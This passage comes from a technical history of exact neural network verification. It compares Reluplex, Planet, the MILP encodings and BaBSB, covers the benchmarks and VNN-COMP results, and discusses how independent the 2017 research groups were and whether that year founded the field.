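They add layers to the network so that it has a single output, which is positive exactly when the property holds. The property is then true if the minimum of this output is positive. The algorithm keeps a list of subproblems and repeats these steps:

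1. Choose a subproblem and split it into parts.
2. For each part, use a relaxation to compute a lower bound on the output. If the bound is positive, discard the part.
3. Evaluate the network at some input in each remaining part. If the output is negative, report a counterexample.
4. Add the undecided parts to the list. If the list is empty, the property is proved.

For the absolute-value network and the property y < 1.5, the new output is 1.5 − y. Interval arithmetic gives it a lower bound of −0.5 for x in [−1, 1] but a lower bound of 0.5 on each half of that range, so splitting the input once at 0 proves the property.

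The tools differ in how they carry out these steps. BaBSB is a new method that Bunel's group designed after comparing the others:

| Tool | What it splits | How it chooses the split | Relaxation of an undecided node | How it looks for a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | A node's phase | Takes a node that needed repeated repairs | Output at least 0, at least the sum, and at most u | Repairs broken pairs |
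| Planet | A node's phase | Follows the SAT solver's general rules | Triangle | Waits until every node has a phase |
| MILP solver | A node's 0/1 variable | Follows the solver's own rules | Big-M constraints with fractional phases | Uses the solver's own heuristics |
| BaBSB | The range of one input | Takes the input whose split most improves a quick bound | Triangle, with bounds recomputed after every split | Tries random inputs |

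This description lets a researcher test each design choice in a verifier separately instead of only comparing whole programs. It also makes new combinations easy to find. Reluplex and Planet both split on phases, but the algorithm doesn't require this. BaBSB splits the input range instead, which gives new bounds for every layer and never creates a part that contains no input.

The unification covers SAT-style learning less fully. Planet's conflict clauses can rule out combinations of phases elsewhere in the search, and the general algorithm has no step for this. Bunel and colleagues mention conflict analysis as another way to discard subproblems, but their methods don't use it.

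### The first outside comparison

Bunel's group ran the public versions of Reluplex and Planet. No open-source mixed-integer verifier was available, so the group wrote MIPplanet. MIPplanet passes the encoding with separate bounds l and u to Gurobi, and takes these bounds from Planet's relaxation. Each tool had one processor core, 20 GB of memory and two hours per property. If a tool returned an input that did not violate the property, the group counted the property as unsolved.

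The comparison used three sets of problems: Ehlers's 500 vehicle-collision queries, 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, and a new set called PCAMNIST. Most tools solved all the collision queries within about ten seconds. These queries were too easy to distinguish between Reluplex, Planet and MIPplanet, which were all extremely fast.

The aircraft networks were harder. In the May 2018 version of the paper, Bunel and colleagues report that Reluplex was the best of the existing methods, solving 149 of the 188 properties (79.26%) within two hours. Planet and MIPplanet solved fewer. BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) within one hour, and it reached 79.26% about a hundred times faster than Reluplex did.

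Planet failed on every aircraft property that had a counterexample. It can find a counterexample only once every node has a phase, while BaBSB may find one earlier by testing random inputs.

The methods also divided their time differently. The table gives the average time per subproblem on 20 of the aircraft properties:

| Method | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|
| Planet | 0.0015 s |
| MIPplanet | 0.017 s |
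| Reluplex | 0.30 s |
| BaBSB | 1.81 s |

Planet examined about 1,200 subproblems in the time BaBSB took for one. BaBSB still solved more properties because its tighter bounds let it discard far more of the search at once. Its rule for choosing which input to split also helped. A simpler version of BaBSB that always halves the widest input range examined about ten times as many subproblems.

To find out why their methods did better, Bunel and colleagues also tested reluBaB, their variant of Planet that recomputes all bounds after each split. It clearly outperformed Planet and came close to the simpler input-splitting method. They concluded that tighter bounds explained much of the improvement, and that the choice between splitting inputs and splitting phases made little difference on these networks.

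Differences in LP solvers complicate this conclusion. Reluplex and Planet used GLPK, while all the new methods used Gurobi, so some of reluBaB's advantage over Planet may come from Gurobi. In the longer journal version of 2020, Bunel and colleagues tell readers to take this "key difference" into account. On the other hand, Reluplex and Planet were written in C++, which is usually faster than the Python used for the new methods. The group had also designed the winning method itself, though it was independent of the 2017 tools.

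### How much the encoding matters

The Oxford group also tested variants of its own mixed-integer encoding, and the results are relevant to the complaint about the Reluplex baseline. On the aircraft networks, replacing the bounds from Planet's relaxation with interval bounds made Gurobi much slower. Gurobi was also slower with a single M per node, as in the Munich and Imperial College encodings, than with separate lower and upper bounds.

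The results also depended on how the query was posed. When Gurobi was set to check only whether the output could be 0 or less, it stopped at the first solution with a value of 0. Some of these solutions were not real behaviours of the network, because of the large constants in the encoding. Bunel and colleagues avoided these errors by setting Gurobi to minimise the output and stop as soon as the value became negative. Only this variant answered all 500 collision queries correctly.

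A poor result from a general solver may therefore be due more to the encoding than to the solver. This supports Lomuscio and Maganti's objection in principle, but even with the best variant of the encoding, the general solver solved fewer aircraft properties than Reluplex.

### Larger networks reverse the order

PCAMNIST consists of 27 problems that vary one feature at a time. The networks classify a handwritten digit as odd or even, using 5 to 784 numbers that summarise the image. Problems were harder when the network had more inputs or wider layers, and when the property was only just true or only just false. These trends were similar for all the methods, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. No method solved more than half of the set.

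The journal version added image classifiers and a set of artificial networks, and the order of the tools changed:

| Problem set | Properties | Networks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 500 | 6 inputs, two small hidden layers | Most tools solved all of them |
| ACAS Xu | 188 | 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs | BaBSB first, Reluplex the best older tool |
| Reduced digit classifier | 1,200 | 784 inputs, 1,226 ReLUs | BaBSR first, except on the hardest properties |
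| Full digit classifier | 1,000 | 784 inputs, 4,804 nodes | BaBSR first |
| TwinStream | 81 | 5 to 25 inputs, highly correlated nodes | MIPplanet first |

Both digit classifiers have two convolutional layers, and their developers trained them to be robust. Bunel's group first selected the easy properties, which MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds. Reluplex, Planet and reluBaB timed out on every one of them. BaBSB solved some but did much worse than MIPplanet, because with 784 inputs it has too many possible splits to evaluate. The general solver thus beat both purpose-built tools from 2017, the opposite of what the aircraft results would have suggested.

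BaBSR, a newer purpose-built method, then beat the general solver. It splits on phases and scores each undecided node by estimating how much fixing its phase would improve the lower bound. It computes all the scores in a single backward pass through the network. It also does not use linear programs to tighten the bounds of individual nodes. Its bounds are looser than reluBaB's, but it can examine many more subproblems.

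On the full classifier, BaBSR did much better than MIPplanet. On the reduced one, BaBSR's lead shrank as the properties became harder, and MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suggest that BaBSR's scores become unreliable after many splits. Each linear program takes only 0.17 seconds on the reduced classifier but at least two seconds on the full one. The one-hour limit therefore allows fewer than 2,000 of them on the full classifier, and the search may end before the scores deteriorate.

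The group designed the TwinStream networks so that the nodes within a layer behave very similarly. Fixing the phase of one node therefore affects many others, and BaBSR's score does not account for this. MIPplanet did best on this set, and the methods that split inputs did worst. The group built every TwinStream property to be true, but Reluplex reported counterexamples for several, and the group counted those properties as unsolved.

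### A hundredfold speed-up, mostly from bounds

Tjeng and Tedrake later added a third author, Kai Xiao, to their paper on mixed-integer verification and retitled it *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. In the February 2019 version, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) report that their verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an image that alters its label.

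This task suits a MILP solver, whereas Reluplex needs a series of yes-or-no queries at different distances. The result seems to conflict with the aircraft comparison, where Reluplex beat a mixed-integer encoding. The input regions probably explain much of the difference, because a small neighbourhood of an image leaves most nodes with a fixed phase, while several of the aircraft properties cover a large part of the input space.

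Tjeng and colleagues could not compare their tool directly with the four earlier mixed-integer verifiers, because none had public code. They instead removed their own improvements one at a time. The test measured whether a robustly trained digit classifier keeps its label when each pixel changes by at most 0.1:

| Version of the verifier | Mean time to compute bounds | Mean time to solve the MILP | Mean number of subproblems |
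|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 |
| Uses linear programs for bounds without trying interval arithmetic first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 |
| Computes bounds for all possible images, not just the neighbourhood | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 649.6 |

The time for computing bounds in the last version excludes almost an hour of preparation, whose results the verifier can reuse for every image.

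In the complete version, Gurobi's search takes about 2% of the total time. For at least half of the images, it examines no subproblems, because the bounds have already fixed so many phases that the general solver has almost nothing left to search. When the bounds are computed without using the neighbourhood, the same solver needs about 700 times as long for the final step. These figures are therefore weak evidence of whether Gurobi searches better than Reluplex, but they do show how much work good bounds can save.

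The same effect explains how the group could verify a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs, most of which never change phase within the neighbourhood. The verifier also drops any class whose score provably never becomes the highest. The number of undecided nodes predicts the difficulty of such a problem much better than network size does, as one would expect from Sälzer and Lange's proof.

### Competition results and partial MILP

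Bunel and colleagues found that linear programming was the main bottleneck for branch and bound on larger networks, and suggested using graphics processors (GPUs) to compute tighter bounds efficiently. The leading tools have since moved toward this approach. VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020, compares verifiers on shared benchmarks. The purpose-built verifier α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and, as Ladner and colleagues report, again in 2026.

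During branch and bound, α,β-CROWN usually computes the bounds by substitution, without an LP solver. Substituting Planet's upper constraints on a and b into y = a + b gave y ≤ 1 for the absolute-value network in the same way. In a large network, these substitutions are mostly matrix multiplications, which a GPU can do for many subproblems at once. A general MILP solver doesn't exploit the network's layered structure in this way.

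Mixed-integer programming remains useful for the queries that this method leaves open. In *Solution-aware vs Global ReLU Selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) return to partial MILP, which gives 0/1 variables to only a few important nodes and keeps the linear relaxation for the other undecided nodes. The property holds if the resulting program has no solution, but a solution may leave the question open.

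One 0/1 variable can be enough even when several nodes are undecided. Suppose again that a violation in the absolute-value network requires both y ≥ 0.6 + 0.5x and y ≥ 0.6 − 0.5x. With triangles at both nodes, the relaxation permits x = 0 and y = 1, so it does not rule out a violation. Now give node a a 0/1 variable and keep the triangle for b:

- If a is active, x is at least 0 and y is at most x + (1 − x)/2 = 0.5 + 0.5x. This is below the required 0.6 + 0.5x.
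- If a is inactive, x is at most 0 and y is at most (1 − x)/2 = 0.5 − 0.5x. This is below the required 0.6 − 0.5x.

Both cases are impossible, which proves the property without a 0/1 variable for b. In a large network, the difficulty is choosing the right nodes. Liao and colleagues score them using the solution of the relaxed problem, which shows where the relaxation differs from the true network. Their verifier first runs α,β-CROWN with a short time limit, then applies partial MILP to the remaining queries. This combination left fewer queries undecided than α,β-CROWN alone.

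## How independent the groups were and how the venues received them

Fifteen people wrote the five papers that appeared between October 2016 and June 2017, and none of them worked on more than one. The groups were independent in that sense, but each cited at least one rival. The Oxford group, whose paper appeared first, did so only when it revised the paper.

### From the first preprint to the end of 2017

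| Date | Preprints | Conferences and workshops |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | DLV (Oxford) | |
| February 2017 | Reluplex (Stanford) | |
| May 2017 | Planet (Bremen) and the Munich encoding, within days of each other | |
| June 2017 | The Imperial College encoding | |
| July 2017 | | CAV in Heidelberg: Reluplex and DLV |
| September 2017 | Sherlock, by Dutta and colleagues | Workshop in Turin: a shorter paper by the Stanford group |
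| October 2017 | | ATVA in Pune: Planet and the Munich encoding |
| November 2017 | Tjeng and Tedrake's encoding, and the comparison by Bunel's group | |
| December 2017 | Fischetti and Jo's encoding | |

The Reluplex preprint had been public for more than five months when the paper was presented in Heidelberg, and three other groups had already responded to it in print.

The release dates don't show when each group began. Planet came out three months after Reluplex. That is a short time to design, program and test a solver, so Ehlers may well have started before Reluplex appeared in February, but he gives no dates.

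### Who cited whom

The table includes citations that a group added when it revised its paper.

| Citing paper | DLV | Reluplex | Planet | Munich | Imperial College |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLV | – | Yes, in revision | No | No | No |
| Reluplex | Yes | – | No | No | No |
| Planet | Yes | Yes | – | No | No |
| Munich | Yes | Yes | No | – | No |
| Imperial College | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |

The groups commonly cited DLV and Reluplex, but none of the five cited the three later papers. The dates partly explain this, since the Stanford group could not have cited Planet in February.

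The Stanford group described DLV as a recent paper and explained how Reluplex differed from it, but borrowed none of its techniques. In the revision of their DLV paper, Huang and colleagues described Reluplex as a method proposed since their first version, and left their own method unchanged.

Ehlers relied on Reluplex more heavily. He cited the Stanford results as evidence for his paper's premise that ordinary SMT solvers struggle with ReLU networks, and he used the Stanford timings to choose which solvers to compare with Planet. He also gave support for max-pooling nodes, which Reluplex lacked, as a reason for a new tool.

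Cheng and colleagues positioned their work similarly. They listed the node types they handled besides ReLUs: max-pooling, softmax and the inverse tangent, a smooth activation function that they could only approximate. They also contrasted their measure of resilience, which covers a whole network, with DLV's analysis of single images.

### Separate groups, or groups unaware of each other?

As far as the author lists show, the five papers were written by different people who did not work together. Only a few of the ten possible pairs could also be independent in the sense that neither group knew of the other's work.

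The Oxford group published DLV more than three months before Reluplex appeared, so it did not derive DLV from the Stanford paper. The Stanford group knew of DLV by February 2017 but may have designed Reluplex before reading about it. In any case, the two methods have so little in common that borrowing is unlikely.

The Planet and Munich groups knew of the two earlier tools, at least by the time they finished their own work. Both papers define part of their contribution by what Reluplex could not do. This does not rule out original work. Planet's triangle relaxation and SAT-based search, for instance, do not come from Reluplex.

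The groups behind Planet and the Munich encoding may not have known of each other's work. Neither paper cites the other, and they appeared almost simultaneously. A missing citation is weak evidence, because authors may leave out work they know about, but the dates make ignorance the likelier explanation for the first versions. That explanation is less convincing for the later versions, which still don't cite each other. Both groups had also read the same earlier work, which helps explain why they agreed on what needed doing next.

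The explicit claim of independence comes from Lomuscio and Maganti in London, who describe the Reluplex work as "conducted independently from this research" and add that it became available some time before their own submission. Reluplex came out more than four months before their paper, so it is easy to accept that it was developed independently. Whether it influenced their own work is less clear, because by the time they wrote their paper they had studied Reluplex closely enough to criticise its Gurobi baseline. They also acknowledged that the Stanford group had already proposed an informal linear encoding of single neurons. They may have started their project before seeing the Stanford work, but they do not say so.

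Lomuscio and Maganti, at Imperial College, list the work on formal verification of neural networks "that we are aware of": DLV, Reluplex, a 2016 linear-programming method by Bastani and colleagues, and a 2003 paper on safety criteria for neural networks. The list omits Planet and the Munich encoding, which had been public for about seven weeks. If the list includes everything they knew of, they arrived at almost the same big-M constraints as the Munich group without knowing of its paper. The big-M method was already standard in optimisation, which makes the overlap less surprising.

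The same list omits older work that the other four groups knew. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella presented a verifier for small neural networks at CAV in 2010. In 2015, Karsten Scheibler and colleagues tried to verify a neural controller for an inverted pendulum, a problem closely related to the pole-balancing problem that the London group chose two years later.

Incomplete reading also affected claims of novelty. Lomuscio and Maganti write that they cannot compare results because no other approach to reachability analysis exists. But Reluplex answers the same kind of question, and they themselves observe that the Stanford aircraft properties have the linear form their method requires. They could fairly claim novelty for the formal proof that a reachability question and its mixed-integer program have the same answer.

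In one version of the DLV abstract, Huang and colleagues likewise describe their work as the "first SMT-based automated verification framework" for multi-layer networks. Pulina and Tacchella had already used SMT solvers on neural networks, as the Stanford group and Ehlers both noted. The claim holds only with the qualification, given next in the abstract, that the framework works directly with the network's code and explores it layer by layer.

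### Why several groups started at about the same time

If the groups did not coordinate, something else must explain why they published within eight months of each other. The papers give several reasons, but the reason given in an introduction is not always why a project began.

Earlier verifiers had to deal with smooth activation functions. Pulina and Tacchella approximated the sigmoid with straight pieces and called an SMT solver. The solver often returned false counterexamples because of the approximation, so the method had to refine it and try again. It handled networks with at most 20 hidden nodes. Scheibler's group used a solver for nonlinear arithmetic and found 26 nodes challenging. A ReLU is already made of straight pieces, so it needs no approximation. Lomuscio and Maganti report that ReLUs had been replacing the sigmoid and similar functions over the previous few years because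 training converges better with them. The spread of ReLU explains four of the five methods well, but not DLV, which was designed for any activation function.

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image can make an accurate network misclassify it. DLV is a direct response to this discovery of adversarial examples. The DLV paper acknowledges discussions with Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, two leading researchers on such attacks. The Munich and Stanford groups also cite this research, but the main Stanford experiments concern advice for aircraft. Ehlers tests robustness to noise without citing the attack papers, and Lomuscio and Maganti treat adversarial inputs as a special case of reachability.

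Self-driving cars are the only application that all five groups give as a motive. The Oxford, Stanford and Munich papers cite the same 2016 report by Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia, who had trained a network to steer a car directly from camera images. Ehlers mentions obstacle detection in self-driving cars, and the London group mentions autonomous vehicles in general. None of the groups verified a network from a real car. The closest tests were Ehlers's simulated vehicle collisions and the highway-driving game that Cheng and colleagues used.

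Only the Stanford group worked on aircraft systems. Two of its members had helped build the ACAS Xu networks, so the group had both the networks and a practical need to verify them.

The Oxford group used Z3, Bremen used MiniSat and GLPK, Munich used CPLEX, and London used Gurobi. Without these mature solvers, small teams could hardly have built verifiers so quickly. But the solvers don't fully explain why the verifiers appeared when they did, since MiniSat dates from 2003 and Pulina and Tacchella were already combining neural networks with SMT solvers years before Reluplex.

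Free software for training networks probably helped too, although the authors do not present it as a cause. With it, researchers in formal methods no longer needed a machine-learning partner to get a network worth testing. Huang and colleagues trained their digit classifier with example code from the Keras library, Ehlers simplified an example supplied with Caffe, and the Munich group used ConvNetJS, which runs in a web browser.

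The linear program of Bastani and colleagues, which keeps every ReLU in one phase, is the only outside work that all five papers cite. It appeared in May 2016, and several groups explained their own methods by pointing to its limits. The Stanford group wanted to cover regions where phases change. Huang and colleagues objected that it verifies only an approximation of the property. Cheng and colleagues noted that its robustness measures come from samples and carry no guarantee for the whole network. The London group considered its encoding too specialised for general reachability.

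Together, the spread of ReLU and the work of Bastani's group explain the timing of the constraint-based methods better than the other causes do. By mid-2016, networks made of linear pieces were common, and a published method could handle one combination of pieces at a time. The obvious next problem was to handle all the combinations. Adversarial examples and self-driving cars explain why people cared about solving it, and they better explain DLV.

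Each group tended to use tools it already knew. Clark Barrett of the Stanford group had co-written the 2006 paper on splitting on demand, a technique Reluplex uses to hand case splits to a SAT solver. Lomuscio had spent years verifying multi-agent systems, where reachability is a standard question. These different backgrounds may explain why the groups solved the same problem so differently.

### CAV and ATVA

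Reluplex and DLV both appeared at the July 2017 International Conference on Computer Aided Verification (CAV), one of the main conferences in formal methods. The Stanford group submitted Reluplex as a regular paper, and the programme committee accepted it after review. The organisers invited Marta Kwiatkowska to speak, and the DLV paper appeared in the proceedings as an invited paper.

The referees judged Reluplex good enough to publish in competition with other submissions, but they may not have checked every step, since gaps in its completeness and NP-completeness proofs were found only later. An invitation, such as the one for DLV, depends more on the speaker and the importance of the subject. The organisers evidently thought that specialists in program verification should hear about neural networks, but the invitation is not evidence that referees preferred DLV to Reluplex or endorsed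 DLV's use of discrete points.

CAV had already published a paper on neural network verification, by Pulina and Tacchella, in 2010. In 2017, however, the subject appeared in the conference's invited talks as well as its regular papers.

Planet and the Munich encoding both appeared in October at ATVA, the International Symposium on Automated Technology for Verification and Analysis. Their papers are adjacent in the proceedings, but neither cites the other. The London paper circulated as a preprint and describes itself as a submission, without naming a venue. The mixed-integer papers from the last months of 2017 were also still preprints at the end of the year.

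The Stanford group presented another paper, on proving adversarial robustness with Reluplex, at the first workshop on Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicles, held in Turin in September. The workshop's subject fits the motive all five groups shared.

None of the five papers appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2017. Bastani and colleagues, by contrast, had published at NIPS, the largest such conference, in 2016. Early responses to the exact verifiers therefore came mainly from verification specialists, who were used to small systems and strong guarantees.

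### Use by other researchers, and doubts

Citations in 2017 are an ambiguous sign of approval, because the groups often cited a rival to point out a weakness. Reuse is a clearer sign. Bunel's group could include Reluplex and Planet in its November comparison because their code was public, but it found no open-source mixed-integer verifier. Releasing code therefore affected how other groups could respond to a paper, regardless of where it had appeared.

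CAV and ATVA do not publish referees' reports, so any doubts the referees had are not public. Most of the scepticism on record comes from the groups themselves. Oxford and Stanford disagreed over discrete points, and each group expressed reservations about its own method.

Huang and colleagues wrote that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of features. Cheng and colleagues called their work "only a first tiny step". They noted that they had analysed fixed networks, whereas developers often keep training a network after it is in use, and that their bounds on disturbance do not generally cover rotated or rescaled images.

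Formal methods traditionally aim to prove correct behaviour in every case. Ehlers doubted that this was realistic for tasks such as recognising obstacles, which nobody can fully specify, and proposed checking selected safety cases instead. He described Planet as "quite fragile and prone to timeouts". He had simplified the digit classifier in his experiments because the original, a version of LeNet, was too large. Solving a single linear program for the lower bound of one node in the original network took more than 30 minutes, and Planet needs such bounds for every node before its search can begin.

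## Whether 2017 founded the field

Between 2016 and 2026, neural network verification gained an annual competition, a textbook and a standard file format. The exact verifiers came out at the start of this period, which makes 2017 an obvious founding date for the field, although Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella had published a verifier at CAV in 2010, and machine-learning researchers were developing their own ways of proving robustness at about the same time as the exact verifiers.

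### Verifiers before 2016

*Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey by Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, traces interest in rigorous checks of neural networks to the early 2000s, when aviation was the main motive. In 2001 Zakrzewski showed how to verify a network's accuracy by mathematical analysis but gave no algorithm for checking properties automatically. The survey therefore dates automated verification from Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 paper, which it calls "seminal". Pulina and Tacchella are two of the survey's four authors, so this judgement is not independent. Their priority still seems secure, because the 2018 survey by Huang and colleagues, two of whom had developed DLV, also lists no earlier verifier in its summary table.

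The 2010 method checks whether a network's output stays within a given range when its inputs stay within theirs. It encloses the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) between straight pieces and narrows the enclosure whenever the solver returns a false counterexample.

Suppose a network computes z = σ(x) − x/4 for x in [0, 1], and the property is z < 0.65. The property holds, because the maximum of z is 0.5, at x = 0. With a single constant range for the whole curve, σ(x) can be anything from 0.5 to 0.73, so the solver may report a false counterexample at x = 0 with z = 0.73. Splitting the range of x at 0.5 rules this out. On the left half, σ(x) is at most 0.62, so z is too. On the right half, σ(x) is at most 0.73 and x/4 is at least 0.125, so z is at most 0.61. Both bounds are below 0.65, which proves the property.

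Planet also starts with an enclosure and refines it, but its enclosure becomes exact after finitely many splits, while an enclosure of a sigmoid never does.

Pulina and Tacchella also anticipated other later work. They used the violations they found to repair the network by changing its weights, and in 2012 they added properties that cover only a region of the inputs, as local robustness does. But their networks were small. According to Huang's survey, those in the 2010 tests had fewer than 10 neurons.

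### The case for 2017

Katz and colleagues reported that Reluplex could prove properties of networks ten times larger than any that existing methods had verified. The network sizes support this claim, since Reluplex handled 300 nodes, while work by Pulina and Tacchella and by Scheibler's group had reached 20 to 26 by 2015. But the older tools had to handle sigmoids, so part of the gain came from a change in the networks rather than in the verifiers.

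The number of groups involved is better evidence. Leofante's survey, although it dates the field from 2010, contains a table that supports 2017. The table classifies 17 works that apply SAT, SMT or mixed-integer solvers to neural networks:

| Year of publication | Works in the table |
|---|---|
| 2010–2016 | 4 |
| 2017 | 11 |
| 2018, up to May | 2 |

Pulina and Tacchella wrote two of the four early works, Scheibler's group wrote one, and Bastani and colleagues wrote the other. Pulina and Tacchella had the idea first, but few others took it up before 2017.

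The 11 works from 2017 also include more than ReLU verifiers. Nina Narodytska and colleagues, for example, verified binarised networks, in which every weight and activation takes one of two values. A plain SAT solver can handle such a network because it involves no real-number arithmetic.

Other researchers could also build directly on the results. CAV's artifact reviewers gave the Reluplex program a badge with the words "consistent", "complete", "well documented" and "easy to reuse". The paper by Katz and colleagues had 1,327 Scopus citations by April 2026. Citations measure attention rather than use, but nearly all the citing researchers must have known about the problem that Reluplex addressed.

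### Proofs from machine learning

The exact verifiers take a trained network as it is. In a paper first released in November 2017, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter instead trained the network so that its robustness would be easy to prove. They enclosed every output the network could give for slightly altered versions of an image in a convex region, using the same triangle as Planet at each ReLU. They trained the network to keep its worst error over this region small.

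Solving a linear program for every training image would take far too long, so Wong and Kolter used the dual problem, a second linear program. Any feasible solution to the dual gives a valid bound on the optimal value of the first program, so the method doesn't need an LP solver to find the best one. They computed a feasible solution with a network similar to the one backpropagation uses in ordinary training.

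Huang's survey reports that Wong and Kolter's method proved an error below 5.8% for a convolutional classifier on test images of handwritten digits, even if an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.1. Planet had taken almost two minutes to prove a comparable property for a single image. But Wong and Kolter's method is incomplete, so it can reject a safe image.

Meng and colleagues come closest to dating the field from this concern with robustness. They trace neural network verification back several decades, but write that research on deep networks "begins with the topic of adversarial robustness". This fits DLV well but Reluplex less well, since the main Reluplex experiments were about advice to aircraft. Certified training came later than DLV, Reluplex and Planet, which were all public before Wong and Kolter's paper.

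The machine-learning work has a stronger claim to the methods that won. The award certificate from VNN-COMP (2021) names Kolter among the nine members of the α,β-CROWN team. Wyllie (2024) reports in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* that the team's leader, Huan Zhang, went on to win the competition four years in a row. The verifier grew out of CROWN, an incomplete method from 2018, which its developers made complete by adding branch and bound. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier of 2026, thus combines bounds from machine learning with exact search.

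### What later researchers kept

The most widely reused product of 2017 is the set of test problems. The 2026 competition still included the ACAS Xu networks with the original ten properties. Since its first 2026 release, MATLAB has included the example program *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, which checks all of the competition's properties for these networks. The problems are now fairly easy. In the results of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), typical times for an ACAS Xu problem range from about one second to two minutes. Reluplex averaged five minutes per network on property 4 and 2.7 hours per proof on property 1. Faster hardware accounts for some of the difference.

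Marabou, which Katz and others presented at CAV in 2019, replaced Reluplex. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* says Marabou has a parallel search that divides a problem into parts. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a new version, but Marabou is not among the 13 tools in Ladner's list of entrants for 2026. α,β-CROWN does not use Reluplex's central idea of repairing broken ReLU pairs before splitting on them.

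Planet's triangle stayed in use longer than the program did. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023), Antal, Masara and Ábrahám call it the "Planet relaxation" and adapt it to other functions, including the leaky ReLU, which multiplies a negative sum by a small constant γ instead of replacing it with 0. For the leaky ReLU, the upper edge of the triangle joins the points (l, γl) and (u, u). If γ = 0.1 and the sum lies between −1 and 1, this edge gives the bound d ≤ 0.55c + 0.45.

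Bound propagation keeps the triangle's upper edge but replaces the two lower edges, d ≥ 0 and d ≥ c, with a single line d ≥ s·c, with any slope s from 0 to 1. A single line makes substitution from layer to layer simple, but how tight the resulting bound is depends on the slope. In the absolute-value network, the two lines are a ≥ s·x and b ≥ −t·x, which add up to y ≥ (s − t)x. Over [−1, 1], this gives a lower bound on y of −1 when s = 1 and t = 0, and of 0, the true minimum, when s = t. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to a method of adjusting such slopes by gradient descent.

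It is hard to say how much of this came from Ehlers. The triangle is the tightest convex region around a ReLU, so anyone looking for that region would find the same one. Some later researchers credit him by calling it the "Planet relaxation", but others who used the triangle may not have learned of it from his paper.

Planet's other main idea, a SAT-style search that learns from conflicts, also has successors. *NeuralSAT* describes a verifier based on DPLL(T), the standard design for SMT solvers. The verifier came fourth in its first competition in 2023 and fourth again in 2026. *DeepCDCL* (2024) applies conflict-driven clause learning to neural networks, and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) applies learned conflicts to series of related queries. This kind of search has remained competitive, although Ehlers's comparison with Gurobi had suggested that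 it was not essential.

The mixed-integer encoding became a standard way to measure robustness exactly, mainly through Tjeng and Tedrake's MIPVerify. Lomuscio's group in London continued with a verifier called Venus, which won a prize (Imperial College London, *Venus wins the Beat-Randgen Award at VNN-COMP'21*, 2021). Chih-Hong Cheng of the Munich group turned to testing self-driving cars. He and his colleagues divided driving conditions by features such as weather and landscape, then used integer programming to choose test cases covering the important combinations.

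DLV had the least influence on later exact verifiers. Its developers dropped the layer-by-layer refinement in their later tools, and none of the leading exact verifiers of 2026 searches a grid of points. The idea of covering a region with finitely many inputs survived in software testing. Huang's survey lists the method of Wicker and colleagues under testing as well as verification because the method divides the input space into boxes and generates one test for each.

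### An extension of Reluplex to convolutional networks

Researchers outside the Stanford group also built on the original Reluplex. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2021) extended it to convolutional networks, which Reluplex could not handle directly. The method runs an image through the convolutional and pooling layers and records the resulting values, called features. Reluplex then searches a neighbourhood of these features for a point to which the remaining, fully connected layers give a different label. If it finds one, the method works backwards through the pooling and convolutional layers to construct an image that would produce that point. The last step is to solve a linear program, and the method discards the point if there is no solution.

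For one handwritten 6, Reluplex proved that no change of up to 0.2 in the features altered the label. When changes of up to 0.3 were allowed, it found features that the network classified as a 5, and at 0.5 it also found features classified as an 8. Xu and colleagues then retrained the network on some of the misclassified images. Its accuracy on other images of this kind rose from 0 to 99.65%, and its accuracy on ordinary digits fell only from 94.98% to 94.89%. This is good evidence that the images are useful for training, but not that the retrained network is robust to other attacks.

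The proofs are weaker than those of the 2017 tools. Reluplex checked a neighbourhood of the features, not of the image, so a small change to the pixels could move the features outside the checked region. The backward step also has a gap. For each patch in a pooling layer, the printed rule lowers any value above the target and leaves the rest unchanged. If the target is 4, the rule turns the values 1, 1, 5 and 6 into 1, 1, 4 and 4. If the target is 7, it changes nothing and the maximum stays at 6, so the image may not reproduce the features that Reluplex found.

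DLV had already reconstructed images from hidden layers in a similar way. Xu and colleagues cite DLV, but as a competitor whose running time grows exponentially with the number of features. Exact tools such as MIPVerify could already verify whole convolutional networks, so their paper shows that Reluplex was a convenient starting point but doesn't show that it could compete with newer tools.

### Workshops, surveys and a file format

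The field's institutions followed within a few years of the first tools. The Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS) held its fourth edition in 2021 and, according to a certificate from VNN-COMP (2023), its sixth in 2023, which puts the first in 2018 if it met every year. The 2024 competition took place at the International Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV). *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) numbers that symposium as the seventh, so it evidently continued the workshop series under a new name. However, the organisers do not number the meetings consistently. Wooding's *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026) lists the 2026 meeting as the ninth, while Ladner's report lists it as the third.

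Surveys and teaching also began in 2018. In May, Leofante and colleagues wrote what they believed was the first survey of the subject. Katz taught it at a summer school in July (*Verification of Machine Learning Programs*, 2018). *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) followed in October and was written for engineers of autonomous systems. *NeuralVerification.jl* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2019) put several competing methods into one software library with a teaching example. Albarghouthi's textbook came out in 2021.

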